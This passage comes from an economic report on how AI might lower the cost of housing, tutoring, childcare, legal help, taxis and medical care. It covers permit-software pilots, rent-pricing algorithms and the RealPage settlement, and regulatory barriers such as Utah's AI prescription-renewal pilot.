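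Delay is a small part of what regulation costs builders. Lynch puts the total at $131,734 per home, including $40,288 for changes to building codes over the past ten years. Software can help a builder show that a wall meets the code, but the builder still has to pay for the wall. These figures come from builders and leave out the benefits of the rules, such as safer homes.

The savings could be larger in cities that are slow to issue permits. The San Francisco Budget and Legislative Analyst (2026) reports a median wait for a building permit of 280 days in San Francisco and 185 days in Seattle. Shorter waits might also persuade builders to start projects they would otherwise have abandoned, and the $4,112 doesn't include that effect.

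### What tests of AI permit checking found

In 2025 Seattle tested CivCheck, software that checks building plans for errors before the applicant submits them. The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* describes a trial on 29 past applications, which staff had rejected for a total of 90 reasons. The trial version could check for 55 of these reasons and caught 48, which is 87% of those 55 but only about half of all 90.

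The software also checked 57 applications against zoning and building rules. It agreed with the city's reviewers 92% of the time, but in 6.4% of checks it passed something they wanted corrected.

Seattle estimates that the AI tool CivCheck could cut the median time to confirm that a permit application is complete from 54.5 days to 29, or to 8 if it covered every requirement. The 8-day projection assumes that applicants would fix every error before submitting. No applicants used the tool during the test, so the city could not measure whether it sped up permits.

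In the next stage, staff check the design against the codes, which takes a median of 161 days. The city projects that partial automation would cut this to 146 days, or to 117 if the software eliminates a whole round of review. About six teams review each plan at the same time, so speeding up one team helps only if it is the slowest. The City of Seattle (2026) notes that its codes contain thousands of requirements, some probably hard to automate, and that simpler codes would help. Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026) reports that Seattle was not ready to adopt the tool fully and was still looking into funding.

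Honolulu reported that CivCheck cut the average number of reviews for one- and two-family homes from 3.4 to 1.4, and applicants' processing time from 73 days to 32.5, according to Business Report's *Cities are turning to AI to speed the housing permit process*. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the permit office may have contributed.

The company that owns CivCheck claims larger reductions. Its co-CEO, Cyrus Symoom, told the news outlet Stateline about replacing three to five rounds of review with one, according to Route Fifty. Honolulu eliminated two rounds on average, and Seattle's more optimistic projection for code checks is a reduction of one round.

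Even a large reduction in waiting time has a modest effect on the price. A builder who owes $100,000 on a lot at 7.5% interest would save about $950 if the permit arrived 46 days sooner. On a $500,000 city lot, the saving would be about $4,700.

### Why home building has become less productive

Making building workers more productive could save much more. If AI raised their output per hour by 20%, the $168,000 labour cost of the NAHB house would fall by a sixth, saving $28,000, or 4.2% of the house's price.

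Construction productivity has been falling. Goolsbee and Syverson found that output per US construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Lesprom Network's *US construction labor productivity falls 30% from 1970 to 2024* (2026) reports a smaller fall, estimated by Goldman Sachs. If wages grow 2% and productivity falls 1% each year, the labour cost of a home doubles in about 23 years.

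Some of the decline could be measurement error, because statisticians may mistake better buildings for higher prices. To avoid this problem, Goolsbee and Syverson counted houses. The industry completed 2.63 single-family houses per worker per year in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. Houses also got bigger, so floor area per worker rose by about 0.5% a year, a quarter as fast as productivity in the whole economy. Garcia and Molloy (2023), in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, concluded that unmeasured improvements in quality could not explain the weak figures.

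Underinvestment doesn't explain the decline either, since capital per worker grew slightly faster in construction than in the rest of the economy. Wages and materials prices rose at roughly the same rate as elsewhere.

Land-use regulation is a more convincing explanation. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* that homes built per worker rose rapidly between 1940 and 1970, then fell sharply as land-use rules became stricter. They argue that these rules keep projects small, which keeps building companies small. A company that builds a few houses a year can't spread the cost of new technology over many homes. According to the Cato Institute's *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, manufacturers spend at least ten times as much of their revenue on research and development as construction companies do.

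D'Amico and colleagues estimate that home builders would be about 60% more productive if their companies were as large as manufacturers. They assume that half of the link between size and productivity is causal, which is little more than a guess. But Goolsbee and Syverson's state data fit the idea that something prevents productive builders from expanding, because states with more productive construction industries did not gain a larger share of the country's building work.

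In *Fragmentation and Turnover Hold Back Labor Productivity in the Single-family Residential Construction*, Nour (2026) instead blames high staff turnover and the division of work among many companies. Nour reports that productivity rose in apartment construction but stayed flat for single-family houses. Goolsbee and Syverson, however, found that the number of apartments completed per worker fell slightly.

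### Could robots and factories help?

Cities have published results for permit software, but there is little comparable evidence on design software or building robots. Neither can save more than the cost of the work it replaces, which for design is $6,480. A robot that halved the cost of drywall and painting, including materials, would save about $12,600, or 1.9% of the house's price. Building a house involves dozens of such jobs, and even framing, the largest, accounts for only about a tenth of the price. A large saving would therefore require machines that can do many different jobs.

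Moving construction into factories, where automation is easier, has not been a simple solution so far. *Productivity in Manufactured Housing* (2026) shows that factory-built homes shipped per employee roughly halved between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s and never fully recovered. This measure overstates the decline in productivity, because the homes got bigger and better, and factories may have started making parts they used to buy.

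### Why landowners may keep the savings

Builders compete for land, so the price of a lot tends to rise to whatever is left after they pay for everything else:

land price = sale price − building cost

Suppose a home sells for $500,000 and costs $350,000 to build, including a normal profit, so a builder can pay $150,000 for the lot. AI then lowers the building cost to $330,000.

| | Before AI | Zoning fixes the number of homes | Builders can add homes freely |
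|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost | $350,000 | $330,000 | $330,000 |
| Land | $150,000 | $170,000 | $150,000 |
| Sale price | $500,000 | $500,000 | $480,000 |

If zoning fixes the number of homes, the same buyers compete for the same homes and the price stays at $500,000. Builders can now pay $20,000 more for a lot, and they bid against each other until the landowner gets the full $20,000.

If builders can add homes, the extra profit leads them to build more. Landlords and sellers compete for tenants and buyers, which lowers rents and prices until building another home is no longer unusually profitable. If similar lots are still available at $150,000, the price falls to $480,000. Most places are somewhere in between, because land becomes more expensive as new homes use up the best sites.

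Cheaper building can also help where homes currently sell for less than they cost to build. If a home would sell for $490,000 and cost $500,000 including land, nobody builds it. Cutting the cost by $20,000 makes the project worthwhile, and the extra homes hold down rents.

Rents would fall slowly in any case, because each year's new homes add little to the existing stock. Zoning reform would increase the benefit of AI by letting builders add homes when costs fall, and perhaps by letting building companies grow large enough to invest in AI. Faster permits can't replace zoning reform, because a city can't approve homes that its zoning forbids.

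### How rent-setting software works

RealPage sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. The US Justice Department alleged that the software used private information shared by competing landlords and had features that limited rent cuts. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but according to the complaint, they had to give a business reason for each floor plan.

Software that recommends rents can raise them by helping landlords act together. Suppose two similar buildings charge $1,500 a month. If only one raises its rent to $1,550, its tenants can move to the other. If the software recommends $1,550 to both and both follow it, tenants can't save money by moving between them.

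But pricing software can also help landlords respond faster to the market. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared buildings with and without the software from 2005 to 2019. Landlords who used it charged less than their competitors during the 2008–10 recession and more during the recovery.

To separate the two effects, Calder-Wang and Kim modelled how tenants choose apartments, then tested whether rents better matched landlords maximizing their own profits or a group maximizing its joint profit. Among landlords using the same software, rents better matched joint profit maximization. They estimate that pricing this way added $25 a month per apartment across 4.2 million apartments. That averages about $2.60 a month for every renter in US metropolitan areas.

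The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) gives a higher estimate of $70 a month, or 4% of rent, for affected apartments in 2023. The council, which advised President Biden, assumed that landlords were coordinating and relied on city-wide averages. Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination using data on individual buildings, so their $25 estimate is more credible. Both estimates leave out any rent increases by landlords who don't use the software but can charge more when their competitors do.

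Other economists argue that coordination has little effect when apartments are almost full. A full building can't take tenants from a competitor that raises its rent, so coordination removes less competition. An article in PYMNTS uses this to explain why the $25 estimate is so small. The increase may not all come from collusion. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are investigating how much of it could come from landlords having better information in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026).

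### The RealPage case

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the company agreed to settle with the department in November 2025. RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, but it can still train its models on private data that are at least 12 months old. It must also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. A court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

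Renters brought a separate case against RealPage and many large landlords. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

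The settlement comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments, before any legal fees. At $25 a month, a tenant who rented for all seven years the settlement covers would have paid about $2,100 extra. The payments therefore repay only a small part of the estimated cost, and the new restrictions will matter more to renters if they work.

Some cities have gone further than the federal settlement. Philadelphia, Providence and Minneapolis have restricted rent-setting algorithms, and tenants in Philadelphia can seek three times their losses or $2,000 per violation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Algorithmic Rent Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026).

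### Competition for construction workers

Besides raising electricity bills, data centres may make homes more expensive to build, because their developers hire workers who could otherwise build housing. Axios reported in spring 2026 that construction wages had risen 4.3% in a year, compared with 3.5% for all workers, and linked the increase to data centres.

If data centres caused the whole 0.8-point gap and home builders had to match it, labour for the NAHB house would cost about $1,300 more. That is only 0.2% of the price, but it is more than the $950 saved by getting a permit 46 days sooner.

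The actual effect on housing is probably smaller for now. NAHB (2026) reported that wage growth in home building had slowed and unfilled construction jobs had declined, as builders started fewer homes. Competition with data centres for workers, especially electricians, would matter more if home building recovered while the data-centre boom continued.

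## Can AI make education, childcare, legal help and transport cheaper?

AI can now tutor students for a graduate school exam about as well as a person can, often for less than $5 an hour, and it can drive a taxi. But so far only tutoring has become much cheaper. School budgets are still rising, childcare prices have kept pace with inflation, and Waymo's driverless taxis were the most expensive rides in San Francisco at the start of 2026. In most of these services, AI either supplements the staff's work or is limited by a rule that requires a person.

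### How well do AI tutors teach?

Staff pay and benefits made up 77% of what US public schools spent per pupil in 2022–23 ($12,761 of $16,560), according to NCES, the federal education statistics agency. One-to-one tutoring needs even more staff time per pupil, so intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per pupil per year.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. The study randomly assigned students to an hour with an AI tutor, an hour with a human tutor on a video call, or an hour of unrelated videos. The 2,383 participants took one test before the session and another after. Those with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra correct answers out of 27. Students with human tutors improved by 0.6 points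 more than those with AI tutors, a difference small enough to be chance. AI and human tutors were clearly equivalent in maths, but the result for verbal questions was less certain.

An AI session cost between $0.07 and $21.24, depending on the model, compared with $75 for a human tutor. The AI figures cover only computing, and the $75 is one tutoring company's published rate from 2018. Handshake AI, the company that ran the study, tested students straight after the session, so the results don't show how much they remembered later. The participants had also volunteered to study for an hour, unlike many schoolchildren.

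*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor in more ordinary conditions, in a two-year randomised trial at 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on the website Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their schools' existing remedial lessons. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. A gain of 0.06 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Intensive human tutoring typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations.

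The AI tutor may have contributed little even to this small gain. The typical pupil messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake, and only one message in seven contained a maths question or a step of reasoning. Earlier research on Khan Academy found similar gains per hour of practice without AI.

The programme was still good value at about $15 per pupil per year, which works out to $25 for a gain of 0.1 standard deviations. If human tutoring costs $3,000 and produces a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, a gain of 0.1 costs $1,000. But the $15 excludes the cost of the teacher who was already in the room, and a school can't get the results of human tutoring by buying five times as much software.

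Use was even lower in two trials of an AI reading tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40% of the pupils meant to use it alone in one district, and 47% in the other, never used it. Giving pupils a human helper raised use by one to four minutes a week but did not improve their reading.

Better-designed AI tutoring might help. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built AI help into maths exercises that pupils had to master before moving on, and found marginal gains on a later test. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a much larger effect, 0.33 standard deviations, from a British trial of an AI tutor for science exams. However, 31% of pupils never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the group without the AI tutor, which could have distorted the result.

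### AI that helps human tutors

AI can also make human tutors more productive. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 British pupils in which a Google model drafted messages to pupils and a human tutor checked each one. Tutors approved 76% of the drafts with little or no editing. Pupils who had this help got the first question on the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for pupils with a human tutor alone. The margin of error on this 5.5-point difference runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

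If a tutor has to check every message, AI saves labour only if the tutor can handle several conversations at once. Most tutors in the trial said the model's most useful feature was that it let them do this. Supervising three pupils at once instead of one would cut the labour cost per pupil by two-thirds.

Tutor CoPilot is an AI tool that suggests replies a tutor can use or ignore. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*Tutor CoPilot*, 2024) randomly gave it to about half of 783 tutors who worked with pupils from mostly low-income families. Pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, so it makes tutoring very slightly more expensive unless tutoring companies use it to hire less experienced tutors at lower pay.

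### Why cheap tutoring has not lowered school budgets or tuition

Public schools spent $17,619 per pupil in the 2024 fiscal year, 6.6% more than the year before, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Public School Spending Per Pupil Reaches Historic High in 2024* (2026). The $15 for Khanmigo is less than 0.1% of that amount, and it adds to the school's spending because the school still employs the same teachers.

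A school would have to employ fewer staff per pupil to lower its budget. Pay and benefits for teaching staff came to $8,425 per pupil in 2022–23. If AI let each teacher take a quarter more pupils, this cost would fall by a fifth, or $1,685 per pupil, about 10% of school spending. None of the school trials tested whether it can. Some states also limit class sizes. Florida's constitution, for example, allows no more than 18 pupils per teacher in core subjects up to third grade. Schools also look after children while their parents work, which an AI tutor can't do.

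Parents pay for public schools through taxes, as British patients do for the NHS, so cheaper schooling would not lower their bills by itself.

College students pay for a degree as well as teaching, and an AI tutor can't award degrees. A new college that relied on AI would need accreditation before its students could use federal loans. Cheap AI tutoring therefore competes with private tutors much more than with universities. A student who would have paid for 20 one-hour GRE tutoring sessions at $75 each could save more than $1,400 by using an AI tutor that costs less than $5 a session.

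### Childcare

Childcare cost an average of $13,184 a year in the United States in 2025, according to Child Care Aware of America's *Child Care in America*. That was 23% more than in 2021, while consumer prices overall rose 24%.

According to the Center for American Progress' *Where Does Your Child Care Dollar Go?*, staff account for 60% to 80% of a childcare centre's expenses. Rent, food, supplies and administration make up the rest. AI can draft lesson plans, messages to parents and subsidy forms, but someone still has to feed the babies, change their nappies and stop them from hurting themselves.

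State law also sets the minimum number of adults. In 2018, New York required one for every four infants and North Carolina one for every five, according to the Center for American Progress' *Methodology for ‘Where Does Your Child Care Dollar Go?’* (2018). A New York centre with eight infants in a room needed two adults there, even if a computer could do much of their paperwork.

A rough calculation shows the most that AI could save a childcare centre on paperwork. The Carsey School of Public Policy's *Operating on Thin Margins* cites a cost model in which a four-classroom centre in New Hampshire costs at least $1.1 million a year to run. The calculation assumes that the centre has an administrative assistant who costs $45,000 a year and does only paperwork, and a director who costs $70,000 and spends half the week on it. It also assumes that teachers' pay is 60% of the centre's costs, and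 that teachers spend two of their 40 paid hours a week on paperwork away from the children.

| Paperwork eliminated | Share of the centre's costs | Saving per child at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's job and half of the director's | 7.3% | $960 |
| Two hours a week for each teacher | 3.0% | $395 |
| Total | 10.3% | about $1,355 |

This is an upper limit, because the software would cost money and some paperwork would remain. To reach it, the centre would have to cut teachers' paid hours instead of letting them spend the extra time with children.

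Any savings might not reach parents either. In the New Hampshire model, a centre would have to charge at least $21,000 a year per infant to cover its costs, but the average price in 2024 was $16,000. Many centres rely on low pay to stay open, so they would have good reason to spend the money on raising wages or covering the shortfall.

Assigning more infants to each teacher would save more than eliminating all the paperwork. A teacher who earns $33,000, the average in the Center for American Progress report, costs $8,250 per infant when caring for four and $6,600 when caring for five. The $1,650 saving comes from giving each baby less attention, and AI does little to make that safer.

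### Legal help

A law firm mostly sells its lawyers' time, and AI can already do some of their work, such as research, summaries and first drafts. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI for legal analysis. Law students who were given access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly.

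Newer tools also improved quality. *AI-Powered Lawyering* describes a trial of OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources. Law students completed six realistic tasks with one of these tools or without AI. Both tools made them substantially faster, and their work was considerably better on four of the six tasks, according to Michigan Law (2025). Both tools date from 2024, so current ones may help more. But practising lawyers are responsible for their clients' cases, so they may spend longer than students checking for invented citations.

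The trials measured time and quality, not fees. Hourly billing would automatically pass the saving on to clients, unlike the fixed fees that Medicare pays doctors. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and AI cuts a job from ten hours to seven, the bill falls from $3,000 to $2,100. The firm loses $900 in revenue unless it fills the three hours with other work, so it has a reason to avoid AI, raise its rate to about $430 an hour or charge a fixed fee of $3,000. With a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until a competitor offers a lower fee.

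A large company can ask several law firms for quotes and insist on a discount for work done with AI, but someone who needs a lawyer once, for a divorce or an eviction, can't easily tell how many hours the case should take.

State rules also limit competition from outside the profession. In general, only licensed lawyers may give legal advice or represent other people, and in most states only lawyers may own a law firm. In Utah, practising law without a licence has been a class A misdemeanour since May 2026 and can be a felony if it causes a loss of more than $1,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Utah H.B. 260*. A company that sold a $20 AI service telling tenants how to fight an eviction would risk breaking rules like these. Tenants can still ask a general chatbot for help with their own case, but they may lose their home if it gets the law wrong.

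Utah and Arizona have both relaxed their rules. Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* (2025) explains that Arizona repealed its ban on non-lawyer ownership and now licenses law firms with non-lawyer owners. In 2020, Utah created a "sandbox" that lets approved companies try new services under waivers. Some waivers cover unlicensed practice as well as ownership, so they matter more for AI than Arizona's reform does. Arizona lets investors pay for a law firm's software, but the firm still needs lawyers to give the advice.

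By early 2024, Utah had authorised more than 50 providers and received about one complaint for every 2,123 services, according to the Pioneer Institute, a think tank that favours such reforms. Researchers at Stanford also found little evidence of harm in Utah or Arizona. But an *Arizona Republic* investigation, described by LawNext (2026), found that Arizona's reform had often attracted profit-focused investors, whose firms drew complaints from consumers across the country.

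Complaints can understate the harm, because clients may not realise that they got bad advice. They also don't show whether the new firms charged less. To find out, researchers would need to compare prices for the same service, such as an uncontested divorce, before and after the reforms and in neighbouring states. In February 2026 a committee advising Utah's Supreme Court was still reviewing the sandbox, and a separate group was working on AI, according to Utah Courts (2026).

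### Robotaxis

A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, removes the most obvious labour cost of a ride. Even so, riders in San Francisco paid more for one from Waymo than for an Uber with a driver. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) reports average fares collected by Obi, a price-comparison app:

| Service | Average fare |
|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 |
| Lyft | $15.47 |
| Uber | $17.47 |
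| Waymo | $19.69 |

Tesla's low fare shows little about what automation saves. Its cars still carried a human safety driver, according to Obi (2026), and Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Waymo's fares had fallen since June 2025, while Uber's and Lyft's had risen, so the gap was closing. Rides from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, could also cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

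An example shows how much a company might save per mile. Suppose a taxi covers 15 miles an hour, including waiting time, and its driver earns $20 an hour. A robotaxi has no driver, but one remote worker who costs $30 an hour looks after ten cars. Each vehicle costs $50,000 and lasts 250,000 miles. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* reports that Waymo aims to get the cost below $50,000.

| Cost per mile | Taxi with a driver | Robotaxi |
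|---|---|---|
| Driver | $1.33 | $0 |
| Remote worker | $0 | $0.20 |
| Vehicle ($30,000 or $50,000) | $0.12 | $0.20 |
| Total | $1.45 | $0.40 |

The robotaxi saves $1.05 a mile, or about $4 on a four-mile ride. The company has to pay for cleaning, depots, mapping and years of software development out of that saving. Baidu's robotaxi costs $28,000 to $30,000 in China, but using a $30,000 vehicle would save only another 8 cents a mile.

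A company with more customers than cars also has little reason to pass on savings, because lower fares would mostly make waits longer. Fares are more likely to fall when fleets grow and several companies compete in the same city. Waymo has been expanding quickly. It had opened in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

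Waymo's invitation-only subscription gives frequent riders 10% of their fares back as credit (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). A rider would have to spend about $300 a month, or 15 average-priced rides, before the credit covered the $29.99 fee.

Fewer crashes could lower costs further by making insurance cheaper. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported in 2024 that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, and the study covered only a few cities. Its 25 million miles were also too few to measure deaths reliably, since Americans drive about 80 million miles per traffic death.

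Riders can benefit from driverless cars only where states allow them. In California, a company needs permission from one state agency to run cars without a driver and from another to charge passengers. New York and Illinois block driverless cars outright, according to Sacra, so people in New York City and Chicago can't use them.

Some of the savings may come at the expense of human drivers. Uber and Lyft drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). The timing alone doesn't prove that Waymo caused the decline.

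Cheaper taxis would save most households little unless they gave up their cars. The average household spends $13,492 a year on transport, which would buy about 685 rides at Waymo's average fare, or fewer than two a day. At Tesla's fare, it would buy more than four a day, which might be enough for some families to manage without a car.

### Which features go with falling prices?

The table separates private tutoring from public schools, because AI has affected their prices so differently.

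| Service | Is it digital? | Can new sellers enter easily? | Does the buyer see the price in advance? | Has the price fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tutoring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for students who switch to AI |
| Public schools | Partly | No | No, taxpayers pay | No |
| Childcare | No | Only with a licence and enough staff | Yes | No, it has followed inflation |
| Legal help | Mostly | No, in most states | Often not | Unclear |
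| Robotaxis | No | Only with permits and a fleet | Yes | Waymo's fares fell but stayed above Uber's |

Private tutoring is the only one with all three features. The GRE study tested 13 AI tutors, and a student who finds one too expensive can switch to another in minutes. Competition between AI companies also keeps lowering the cost. For example, Google halved the price of Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of its cheaper models, during 2026.

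A visible price isn't enough for AI to make a service cheaper, since parents already know exactly what childcare costs. Being digital isn't enough either. The same AI models can produce tutoring and legal advice, both of which are text, but anyone can sell GRE lessons, while a company that sells legal advice usually needs lawyers. The difference exists because a wrong answer about an eviction can make a family lose its home, while a wrong answer in a practice test does a student very little harm.

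Five services are too few to establish a general rule. Tutoring shows the clearest price drop, but it is a small part of most budgets. The average household spends $1,583 a year on education of any kind, so even free tutoring would save most families far less than a 10% cut in the cost of housing or transport.

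## Why is AI used less than it could be in regulated markets?

Regulation helps explain why AI rarely replaces clinicians, but it explains much less of why most businesses use little AI. Many AI tools need no approval, and hospitals under the same federal rules differ widely in how much AI they use. Old software, the cost of reorganising work and tasks that still need a person also limit how much businesses use AI.

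### How far use lags behind ability

*Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) distinguishes between tasks that AI could technically do, the smaller set for which a tool exists, and the still smaller set for which people use one. It cites Massenkoff and McCrory, who found that people use large language models for far less of an occupation's work than estimates of AI's abilities would predict.

About a fifth of US businesses use AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The table's figures for other industries come from a slightly earlier round of the same survey, reported in Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026).

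| Industry | Businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% |
| Healthcare | about 20% |
| All businesses | 19.8% |
| Retail | about 14% |
| Manufacturing | about 12% |
| Construction, transport | under 10% each |

A business counts as a user if it used AI for anything in the previous two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of users had AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Only about 10% of users had replaced a task that an employee used to do, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. That is roughly 2% of all US businesses. Only about a tenth of the businesses surveyed replied, so the true figures could differ somewhat.

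Hospitals have gone further with some kinds of AI. In 2024, 71% of them had predictive AI in their electronic records, according to ASTP, the federal office for health information technology. Predictive AI estimates risks, such as which patients are likely to return to hospital. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) and Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?* show how much its use varied:

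| Hospitals with higher use | Share | Hospitals with lower use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | Independent | 37% |
| Urban | 81% | Rural | 56% |
| Not critical access | 80% | Critical access (small and remote) | 50% |
| Using the leading records software | 90% | Using other records software | 50% |

Generative AI was less common. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used it within their records software (*Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, Becker's Hospital Review). In a Deloitte survey cited by HIT Consultant (2026), about 30% of health systems used generative AI at scale in some areas, but only 2% did so throughout the organisation.

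### The rules a medical AI tool has to meet

Suppose a company makes software that diagnoses ear infections from a photo and prescribes an antibiotic. To sell it in the United States, the company would have to deal with device approval, medical licensing, liability, privacy law and payment.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. A company selling a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A new kind of device needs a separate review, and the riskiest devices generally need clinical trials. Since 2016, federal law has exempted administrative software and some tools that advise clinicians, as long as the clinician can check the reasons for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the ear infection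 tool would need the FDA's permission.

That permission would not allow the software to write the prescription. State and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe, and states also decide who may practise medicine. The company would need a doctor to sign each prescription, or a state willing to waive its rules.

If AI software makes a mistake, a court might have to decide whether the company, the clinic or a supervising doctor is responsible. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) cites research by Price and colleagues suggesting that liability law tends to favour doctors who follow standard care over those who follow an AI recommendation. A doctor is therefore legally safer ignoring the software when it recommends an unusual treatment, even if it is right.

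Privacy law restricts how clinics share patients' records. A clinic that sends records to an AI company generally needs a contract that sets out how the company will protect them. In a survey by the American Medical Association, 86% of doctors said assurances about data privacy were critical to wider use of AI, according to HIT Consultant.

Finally, the company would need someone to pay for the software. A clinic may earn nothing from a test that lacks a suitable billing code, and even with a code, the fee has to cover the software's cost.

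Medicare pays for the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease even though no doctor reviews its reports, so a tool can meet all these requirements, although this one doesn't prescribe anything.

The European Union has a similar system for devices. An independent body must check most diagnostic software before a company can sell it, and the company can then sell it in every member country. National governments still decide who may practise medicine. In Britain, the company would need to meet the national medicines and devices regulator's requirements, then persuade the NHS to buy the tool. Neither system automatically lets software replace a doctor.

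### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions. The system covers 192 drugs for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections.

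In Utah's pilot, an AI chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A patient enters the drug's name, uploads identification and pays $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or transfers the patient to a doctor.

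Paying the $4 fee saves patients money only if they would otherwise pay more. Many clinics renew prescriptions without a visit, so some patients may be paying $4 for convenience. If a visit costs $200, patients as a group break even when one in every 50 renewals replaces a visit.

When ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported on the trial in July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, so the trial had not yet tested prescribing without a doctor. Doctronic expected to end these reviews soon. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription and the doctor would not. These renewals would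 not necessarily have harmed patients, since a doctor might only have wanted more information. But the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to stop the programme in March, citing the risk of side effects and drug interactions. The board's chair, Alan Smith, said it had learned about the launch from the news. None of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor. Some experts also think the software needs FDA permission, but the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

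In October, Utah expanded the experiment with pilots for acne treatment, prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The acne pilot goes further than Doctronic's because the AI can start a treatment instead of continuing one that a clinician chose. The service, from Nolla Health, starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The new pilots could eventually provide medication and care plans without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026).

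Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act, introduced in January 2025, would let FDA-authorised AI qualify as a prescriber, but companies would still need permission from each state.

### Is regulation the main cause?

AI tools that don't need approval often spread much faster than those that do, as we would expect if approval were the main obstacle. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* describes a survey in which 79% of healthcare organisations used ambient scribes. Tools that advise on clinical decisions were still mostly in pilots. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals using predictive AI also grew by 25 percentage points for billing and 16 points for scheduling.

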